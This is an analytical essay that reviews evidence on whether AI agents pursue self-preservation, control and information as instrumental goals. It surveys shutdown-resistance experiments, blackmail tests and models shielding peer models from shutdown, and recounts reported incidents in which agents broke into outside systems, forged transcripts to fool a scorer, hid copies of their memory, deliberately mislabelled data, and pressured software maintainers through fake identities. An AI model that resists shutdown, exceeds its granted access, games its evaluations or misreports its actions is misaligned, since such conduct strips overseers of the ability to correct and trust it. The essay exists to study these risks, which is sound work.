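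Fourie then applies what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If a saw is to cut wood, it has to be made of something hard. Similarly, if an AI system is to pursue a purpose over a long period in a particular environment, it needs certain conditions, such as a supply of energy. Fourie thinks this explains why robust instrumental tendencies appear. He adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident, when training, user requests and infrastructure combine in ways that the system's purpose doesn't require.

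The accidental cases are a useful addition because they cover systems that picked up a habit or a persona by chance. But the argument from necessity shows only what a system needs, not whether it will try to get it. A language model needs electricity, for example, but the staff of a data centre supply it. The model would seek electricity itself only if it also met conditions like Carlsmith's.

Fourie also points out that AI systems have layers. Hardware supports a trained model, the model supports a service, and the service operates within a company or other institution. People can impose different purposes at each level, and these may conflict. In the agent that looks after the shop's website, for example, the model may have no goal of persisting, while the software restarts it every hour and the company has strong reasons to keep the service going. An engineer who looked only for a survival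 goal in the model's network would miss most of what keeps the agent running.

Carlsmith offers a practical version of management that distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult and risky. He thinks researchers have focused too much on extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or safeguards that would hold however bad its motives were.

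Fourie's necessity also depends on the purpose, the length of time and the environment, all of which designers can change. A company that runs an agent for five years with access to its own servers will probably have to manage the agent's reasons to protect them. If the company can get the same work from a service that stops after each job, it may be able to remove most of those reasons instead.

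## Do current models show these tendencies in controlled tests?

Researchers usually test for these tendencies by giving a language-model agent a task, letting it learn that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, and recording what it does. If the agent interferes, it may be trying to finish the task, as in the argument about fetching coffee. It may also be imitating familiar stories about machines that fight to survive, or following instructions that seemed to put the task first. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the set-up, but not from a single run. An agent that cares only about the task should accept shutdown once the task is finished. If the agent is imitating fiction, it should react to details that make the situation read like fiction. If unclear instructions caused the interference, clearer ones should stop it.

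In the earliest tests, researchers only asked models questions. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that models trained more on human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would act. In the 2026 paper's own tests, a very small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in made-up shutdown scenarios, and the paper warns that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

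### A shutdown script in a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research, an independent AI safety lab, gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched the model off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it bypassed the script and answered more problems.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews this experiment and several like it. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5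 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message explicitly told it to comply even if this interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Some accounts give higher figures. Mao cites a peak of 97 per cent under explicit instructions not to interfere, and Chin says Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time under the strongest wording. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is probably more reliable because it gives a separate rate for each wording. The higher figures may come from runs that put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. BlueDot's small replication, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was there.

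Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still unclear. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they told three leading models that the shutdown took priority and that they could allow it by continuing to ask for the next problem. The models stopped resisting. They also did not resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. BlueDot repeated the comparison on OpenAI's o4-mini, with 100 runs of each version. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's.

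*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post about the DeepMind work, adds that in simple scenarios models always complied with shutdown if nothing in their instructions conflicted with it, as we would expect of an agent that resists only to finish its work. TRT World reports a result that fits this explanation less well: in Palisade's updated experiments, models resisted more often when told "you will never run again". A model that cared only about the maths problems would have no reason to mind whether the shutdown was permanent. But the line is also dramatic and could lead a model to respond as if it were writing fiction, and DeepMind's result suggests that permanence makes little difference once the instructions are clear.

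Unclear instructions and instrumental reasoning can both be part of the explanation. The maths problems gave the models a goal, the shutdown would have kept them from reaching it, and getting round the script let them carry on. Telling them that shutdown came first changed what they were trying to do. So the results are evidence against a desire for survival strong enough to override clear instructions, but not against the coffee argument. They also don't show what a model would do when nobody had thought to state the priority, and people who give agents long and varied jobs can't foresee every conflict of this kind.

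*Revisiting the shutdown problem* warns against drawing large conclusions from one task in which resisting did no significant harm. It attributes most of the problem to Grok 4 and suggests that the other twelve models' results may be evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but without them the three most capable models nearly always bypassed the shutdown script.

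### Shutdown requests in ordinary coding work

A test built on one scenario may not show how a model behaves in other kinds of work, and models can learn to recognise the test once accounts of it enter their training data. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), found a way to turn almost any recorded job into a shutdown test. They take the record of an agent partway through a job, insert a message telling it to stop, and ask a model to respond as if the work were its own.

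They used 50 jobs from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains software bugs, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks for an agent working at a command line, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions with real developers. They tested seven models with six messages, each sent at ten points in every job, for 63,000 tests in all. The messages ranged from a plain request to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check that the message carried its operator's digital signature. Carrying on with the work also counted as non-compliance.

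The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. These rates are low, but they would matter to an operator who relied on the off switch often. If each request had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred requests would be about 76 per cent.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the test on the first two collections, without giving the agents a way to check the signature, and planted fake shutdown requests in files the agents read while working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

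| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

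Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't verify but none of those it could, and it obeyed only one of the fakes. Its apparent resistance therefore looks more like caution about who was giving the orders than like self-preservation. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems very obedient in the middle two columns, but anyone who could insert a line into its files could usually stop it.

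On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion doesn't explain all of them. Some models gave the unfinished work as their reason. When warned about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply the fix before the budget ran out. In another test, it confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked to postpone it, because it had finished the fix but not yet submitted it. On SWE-bench, models resisted more often late in the job than early on, which also suggests that they resisted in order to finish. On Terminal-Bench, though, they resisted least near the end.

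Biyani and colleagues had another AI system sort the stated reasons into categories. Many of the reasons were about finishing the task or doubting the request. Apart from a catch-all group, none of the categories was about the model's own survival. However, about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

### What the prompt supplies

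In the best-known experiments, from June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, as Chin describes it, the model found that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed milder ways for the models to reach their goals. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

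Later work suggests that the prompts contributed a lot to such behaviour. Google DeepMind research from March 2026, summarised for Fortune by Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, traced it largely to wording that stressed how important it was to achieve the original goal. Without that wording, which companies almost never use, the chance of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), every model tested made risky choices more often when the prompt stressed the mission, the model's own value or its long-term interests.

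*SchemeArena* (2026) tested agents with an explicit long-term goal, with pressure, with both, and with neither. The goal had a larger effect on scheming than the pressure did. It brought the rate of scheming to between 74 and 81 per cent in four models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These results make it unlikely that the models valued survival for its own sake, since such a desire wouldn't depend so heavily on the goal in the prompt. They fit the instrumental explanation well, because an agent with a stronger or longer-lasting goal has more to lose from being switched off and so should resist more. They also match Carlsmith's condition that an AI must care about outcomes over a long enough period. That the prompt supplied the goal is somewhat reassuring, because developers write prompts, but less so if customers want agents with long-term goals or if later models infer such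 goals from weaker hints, as *SchemeArena* warns they might.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much a few lines added to the end of a prompt could raise or lower these tendencies. The test has 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, gaining access and escaping monitoring. One ending told the model to put completing its objective without interruption first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other demanded transparency and compliance with human overrides. A second AI model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed an instrumentally useful strategy, such as evading monitoring.

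The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions gave such a response 82 per cent of the time with the first ending and 3 per cent with the second. Versions without that training changed much less, from 60 to 25 per cent at the same size, presumably because they are worse at following any instruction. Hoscilowicz argues that greater capability therefore need not make a model harder to steer, and points out that the larger of the two instruction-trained models had the lower rate under the restraining ending. Those rates were 2.8 and 4.2 per cent, apparently a difference of one response, and Hoscilowicz rightly advises readers not to interpret gaps that small.

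Every condition in the study included an added ending, so the results don't show what these models would do by default. The scores also measure only what the models wrote, not their actions. The results do show that a few lines of text can make the same model look dangerous or harmless. For models whose weights anyone can download, this sensitivity helps malicious users as much as careful ones.

### Learning the part from stories

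Anthropic believes that the blackmail behaviour came primarily from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). On this view, when a model is about to be shut down and has a secret it could use for blackmail, it continues the scenario as similar stories in its training data do.

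Later training results lend this some support. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training Claude on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave) and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its conduct, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. Training on prompts similar to the blackmail test also lowered the blackmail rate, but didn't improve results on a separate assessment of the model's behaviour. Chin reports that examples of AI safety principles and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The Next Web (2026) reported that by May 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the evaluation.

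However, the success of the remedy doesn't establish the cause. A model might learn to behave well from good stories even if it originally learned to blackmail because it was rewarded for completing tasks. Palisade has suggested a similar origin for shutdown resistance, since reinforcement learning on maths and coding mostly rewards correct answers and may teach models to work around obstacles. The explanations can also overlap, because a model could learn the instrumental argument itself from fiction, where computers often point out that they can't complete the mission if someone turns them off.

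Researchers can train the tendency into a model with text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on single answers that argued against shutdown because it would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The paper tested them in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement or loss of access. In one reported conversation, a trained model argued for its own continuation, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. This shows that training text can be enough to produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in Claude.

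A score of zero is also reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising an evaluation. Its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, although this rate is still far below those of the earlier models.

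### Protecting other models

In spring 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models would also protect each other. According to Kahn, they asked each of seven models to evaluate another model or manage its files, where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent this, and the prompts didn't stress the importance of the task. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or moving its files to safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused to continue, while the others tended to act covertly.

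In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and in 31 per cent when another model was present.

The coffee argument doesn't easily explain this. Saving the other model didn't help with the assigned job, and often meant doing it badly. A model might protect a useful partner as a means to some other goal, but all seven also gave some protection to uncooperative models. The research team lists role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve models as possible explanations. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that they don't know which is right. The jump from 1 to 31 per cent makes it hard to treat a single test as a measure of the strength of a model's motive to survive, since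 the model's own shutdown was at stake both times.

Other experiments keep the facts the same and change only whose interests are at stake. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has models decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. As Mao describes it, each model decides once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. If it invents reasons why switching would be expensive in the first role and dismisses the same expenses in the second, that counts as bias. Because the facts are the same in both roles, the old system's merits can't explain the difference. But a model could also produce this pattern by acting out the role the prompt assigns.

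Lynch and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a model's behaviour depends on its consequences. They asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models out of such refusals. In another, it said that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose.

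Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time when an honest label would have trained the refusals away, compared with 17 per cent when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74 and 3 per cent. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the prompt said the labels were for. This is good evidence that the models chose a label as a means to an end, and the end resembles goal preservation. One model wrote that an honest label would train future versions of itself to stop doing what it had just done.

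This differs somewhat from the behaviour Omohundro predicted. A model may want future models to refuse unethical orders because it thinks that is right, without being concerned about its own goals in particular. Lynch and colleagues also chose refusals that Claude models tend to find morally important, so the much lower rates for other developers' models, between 1 and 14 per cent, don't show that those models would be honest about something they cared about. Clearer instructions made a difference here too, as a stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 86 to 7 per cent, mostly because the model declined to give a usable label.

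Lynch and colleagues also describe a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, running as an agent with wide permissions, had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began shutting it down, it first copied its memory files to a public site. When told to remove the copy, it deleted the visible one and made a hidden one. The researchers found this by searching for failures and adjusting scenarios until some appeared, so the case shows that a current model can behave this way, but not how often.

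### Does agreement between models show convergence?

Chin argues that these findings should be taken seriously because Anthropic, Palisade and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, got similar results even though they used different methods and tested models from several companies. That makes it less likely that one lab's mistake explains the findings. But supporting the claim about architectures requires tests on different kinds of system, and independent experiments don't provide that evidence if they all use similar models.

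Nearly every system in these experiments is a language model, and their training texts largely overlap. The tendency could come from the same science fiction, which all of them were trained on, or from being rewarded for completing tasks, which was part of training for most of them.

A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If n results all share a correlation of ρ with one another, they contain about as much information about the average as

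n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 16 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.9. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring it above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation that applies here, so the numbers are only an illustration, but a hundred language models might say little more than a few about how a different design would behave.

Chin also mentions a Palisade test in which a robot sometimes resisted shutdown, and sees it as a sign that the problem may extend beyond chatbots. But if a language model makes the robot's decisions, the test adds a physical body without testing a different architecture.

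In the Terminal-Bench tests without a signature check, non-compliance ranged from 3.7 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol to 47.5 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B, although every model faced the same tasks and messages. Stopping would have left the job unfinished for all of them, so the usefulness of continuing can't explain the gap. Chin takes similar differences in Palisade's tests to mean that the behaviour depends on particular training choices and isn't inherent to language models. Claude's drop to zero on the blackmail test also supports this interpretation.

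Results are also mixed on whether more capable models resist shutdown more. In Palisade's experiment, the three most capable models resisted most. In the ShutdownMod tests with a signature check, Qwen, a comparatively small model, had the highest average resistance rate. If greater capability reliably led models to the same instrumental goals, we might expect a more consistent pattern, although developers have been training their newest models not to behave this way.

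### Control and information have had less attention

Most of these experiments test persistence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and assesses eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI. The eight include self-preservation but not resource acquisition. The review rates self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the newest ones.

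Most of the evidence on control comes from tests that weren't designed to measure it. When Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal in 2024, the model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests, according to Chin. Without the strong wording, it did so in less than 1 per cent. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated security job in which Gemini 3.1 Pro learned that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It then made unauthorised changes, recorded an approval that a manager hadn't given, and deleted files after learning that such changes could reduce its access. The model seems to have been protecting its permissions, but this is a single case found by researchers who were looking for failures.

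Researchers could directly test whether an agent seeks control as a means or out of habit by giving it enough computing power for a finite job, letting it take more, and varying whether the extra would help. None of these experiments used that design.

Information-seeking has had even less direct study, although ShutdownMod provides some indirect evidence. On Terminal-Bench, suspicion was the most common reason models gave for not stopping, accounting for 39 per cent of non-compliant responses. The models could have checked the signature with little effort to find out whether the request was genuine, but Biyani and colleagues found that few of the suspicious models did so. An agent that would have stopped for a genuine request should have checked, by the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The models that did not check either intended to carry on whatever the answer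 was or failed to look for a fact that could have changed their decision.

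## What have AI agents sought when they went beyond their task?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had designed these tests to tempt an agent into seeking power or avoiding shutdown, so the incidents are a useful check on the laboratory experiments. But they came to light because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents keep to their task. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants investigators to establish the motives behind the most serious ones.

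### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

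Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness gave no route to the flag. But within hours, the agents on the board worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right ones. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without using the specified weakness. They hoped that records of other runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

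OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's explanation fits the details better, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR also used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Each agent could have several reasons.

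| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly sought the scorer, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other runs. These numbers are rough, because METR had no time to inspect the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. They also cover only agents that joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched on the benchmark never used the board.

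### Was this information-seeking as an instrumental goal?

The agents were clearly seeking information, and most of them seem to have wanted it as a means to something else. Knowing how the scorer worked was useful because it could have changed what they submitted. The value of looking depends on what the agent believes beforehand, so it doesn't matter that the check was imaginary.

Some of the agents' choices also resemble a calculation of what the information was worth. One agent suggested leaving behind a script that would report on the scorer after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. It later prepared another script that might also have tricked the scorer. Minutes before submitting, it estimated that the trick would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might have a more than 20 per cent chance of spoiling its own task, so it deleted the script.

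Another agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the programs it had to break into. They found none, and it then seemed to stop pursuing the attack. If it had valued access to the servers for its own sake, it would probably have continued. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of its computation budget.

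Other agents had a much vaguer purpose. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain some new idea, and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. An agent might reasonably explore like this because it doesn't yet know which facts matter, but it might also do so because training taught it to explore whenever it got stuck.

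The agents' shared interest in the scorer is therefore good evidence of instrumental reasoning but poor evidence of convergence. They had different programs to attack, but they all had to get past what they thought was the same scorer, so their interest in it doesn't show that agents with other aims would be interested too.

### Access, credentials and altered records

Earlier events at OpenAI are closer to convergence, because the tasks had less in common. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI says the agent tried to get online by attacking the internal service that supplied agents with software. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file. By late May, agents were using the service to reach the internet, and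 in June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service.

Agents tried to get wider access in tasks as different as a spreadsheet and a hacking exercise. In the spreadsheet case, they only sought access that the task itself required. The June agents seem to have gone further, since administrator rights let them run commands on the service for about a week and could have helped with many different tasks. In July, some agents explicitly reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to their peers, and two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

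The July agents also tried to control what the scorer would see, by developing ways to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found successful examples in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied, all of them small tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. But the same methods may also mislead a person who relies on the transcript.

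Some agents left useful forms of control unused. One found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, citing the ethical risks, though it went on using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. The objecting agent may later have joined the attack. These cases are exceptions, since METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

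### The AI Security Institute's runs

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models, with internet access allowed and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The institute traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine Mythos runs aren't independent.

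In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created false identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. It also tried to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful files. The agent apparently sought control over other people's machines to solve the challenge, and information about the maintainers to get that control. According to AISI, the agent did this to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

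None of AISI's agents tried to break out of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they ran. OpenAI's agents did break out of theirs, but they had no permitted route to the internet, whereas AISI's agents already had access. This suggests that OpenAI's agents broke out to reach things on the internet, not to escape confinement for its own sake. The comparison is loose because the two organisations used different tests and mostly different models.

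### Little sign of a wish to survive

The Hugging Face case provides some of the clearest evidence against a general desire to stay running. The agents' experiments often depended on volunteers willing to risk ending their own runs. One agent agreed to attempt an action that might crash it permanently. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and the others then warned each other not to repeat it. Another agent had a large budget left but agreed to stop early so that the group could learn about the scorer, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to nothing.

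Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, because their transcripts showed that they had already seen the flag, so they had little reason to protect their own runs. This fits the coffee argument, which implies that an agent has a reason to keep running only while it can still complete its task. Volunteering also shows that they gave some weight to the other agents' success, unlike a robot that cared only about its own task. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and thinks this habit carried over to the message board.

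The agents did more to preserve their work than to preserve themselves. They backed up notes in case their containers were reset. The agent that started the main board passed its findings to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This fits Bostrom's view that a software agent may have little reason to preserve any one copy of itself. But handing over notes is also good practice in shared work, and nobody was trying to change these agents' goals, so the case provides little evidence about goal preservation.

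Security engineers use "persistence" to mean lasting access to a machine, so incident reports can mislead readers who take the word to mean that an agent kept itself running. In June, an agent created a permanent administrator account on OpenAI's software service. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The access lasted in both cases, but it did not ensure that any agent would keep running.

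When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait for it to be restored, and one told the board that its credential no longer worked. None of the examples METR quotes shows an agent trying to stop people from shutting it down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the model would have resisted if being turned off had threatened its score. We can't tell from the incident, because many of the runs ended suddenly, probably from an outside cause, and the agents don't seem to have expected this.

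### Harm without a further goal

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is harder to interpret. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. An agent that is told to break into a practice network, and is accidentally given access to a real one, may break into the real one without wanting anything beyond its assignment. Such breaches could do just as much damage, but they would be weak evidence that an agent sought control on its own initiative.

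Some harmful behaviour doesn't seem to serve any goal. GPT-5.6 sometimes deleted users' files, and in *AI #178* Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee's explanation that the model was usually trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. Astral Codex Ten mentions that Mythos once got onto the open internet and posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Anthropic took this as an attempt to demonstrate success. The posts presumably made it easier for people to notice and close the security gap, so they are hard to explain as a step towards more control.

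The table sorts the cases by what the agents appeared to seek.

| Case | Control | Information | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, May | Internet access | Missing files | No clear sign |
| OpenAI's software service, June | Administrator rights | Shared through notes | Lasting access only |
| Hugging Face, July | Credentials, servers, altered transcripts | How the scorer worked; solutions | Work handed on, runs given up |
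| AISI's runs, July | Other people's machines | Facts about the maintainers | Accounts left for later agents |
| Anthropic's breaches | Entry to real systems, perhaps as assigned | Unclear | No clear sign |
| GPT-5.6's file deletions | None | None | None |

### What do the incidents confirm?

Zvi's explanation is that the models "just want to complete tasks", even by methods they know the user wouldn't accept. Astral Codex Ten similarly calls the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Both explanations are compatible with instrumental convergence, because an agent that wants to complete a task, and is good at finding means, will look for access and information when it lacks them. The July agents reasoned this way at length, and knew that their actions were out of scope. This is good evidence for the step that philosophers such as Thorstad consider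 hardest to establish, which is that agents will pursue access and information because these are useful.

The attack is much weaker evidence that agents with *most* final goals would do the same. Arepo has a point in objecting, in an essay of October 2026, to explaining the attack by instrumental convergence. The goal of passing the test is enough to explain it. Someone who had never heard of the convergence thesis could have predicted that an agent determined to pass an impossible test would try to cheat. The thesis would have more support if agents with quite different goals had attacked Hugging Face's servers.

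The amount of convergence also depends on how we describe the agents' goals. If each agent wanted to do its own task, agents with many different goals converged on seeking internet access. But if they all wanted a high score, they had the same goal, so seeking the same thing wasn't convergence. The July agents' behaviour favours the second description. They were instructed to use only the specified weakness, and many knew this was impossible. An agent that wanted to do the task as set would have reported failure, but these agents tried to make it look as though they had succeeded.

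Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a route the designers didn't intend. OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved. One agent that had to recreate a hidden software library broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp but had no tool for setting the time, so it gave itself full control of the machine. Both earned a reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. Over part of one training run, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

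Training like this could make agents seek access out of habit, and models do pick up pointless habits. Astral Codex Ten cites GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5 per cent of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had rewarded using the calculator. The July agents made detailed plans, so habit can't be the whole explanation, but it may explain why they turned to probing so readily.

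OpenAI also blames the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. At AISI, some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. Faulty tests made the behaviour more likely, but they don't explain why the agents broke in somewhere instead of giving up. AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

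Zvi objects to treating the July attack as mainly a security failure, because better sandboxes wouldn't change what the models were trying to do. That seems right, although instructions may change it a great deal. The models in the attack had simpler instructions and fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that when models ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get, their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. Clearer instructions had a similar effect in the shutdown tests.

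The 700 agents in the attack are closer to one observation than to 700. About 95 per cent were copies of one OpenAI research model, trained to be unusually persistent, and they read each other's messages and took assignments from each other. The AISI and Anthropic cases add models from a second company, but these are also language models working on hacking tasks with tools and long budgets.
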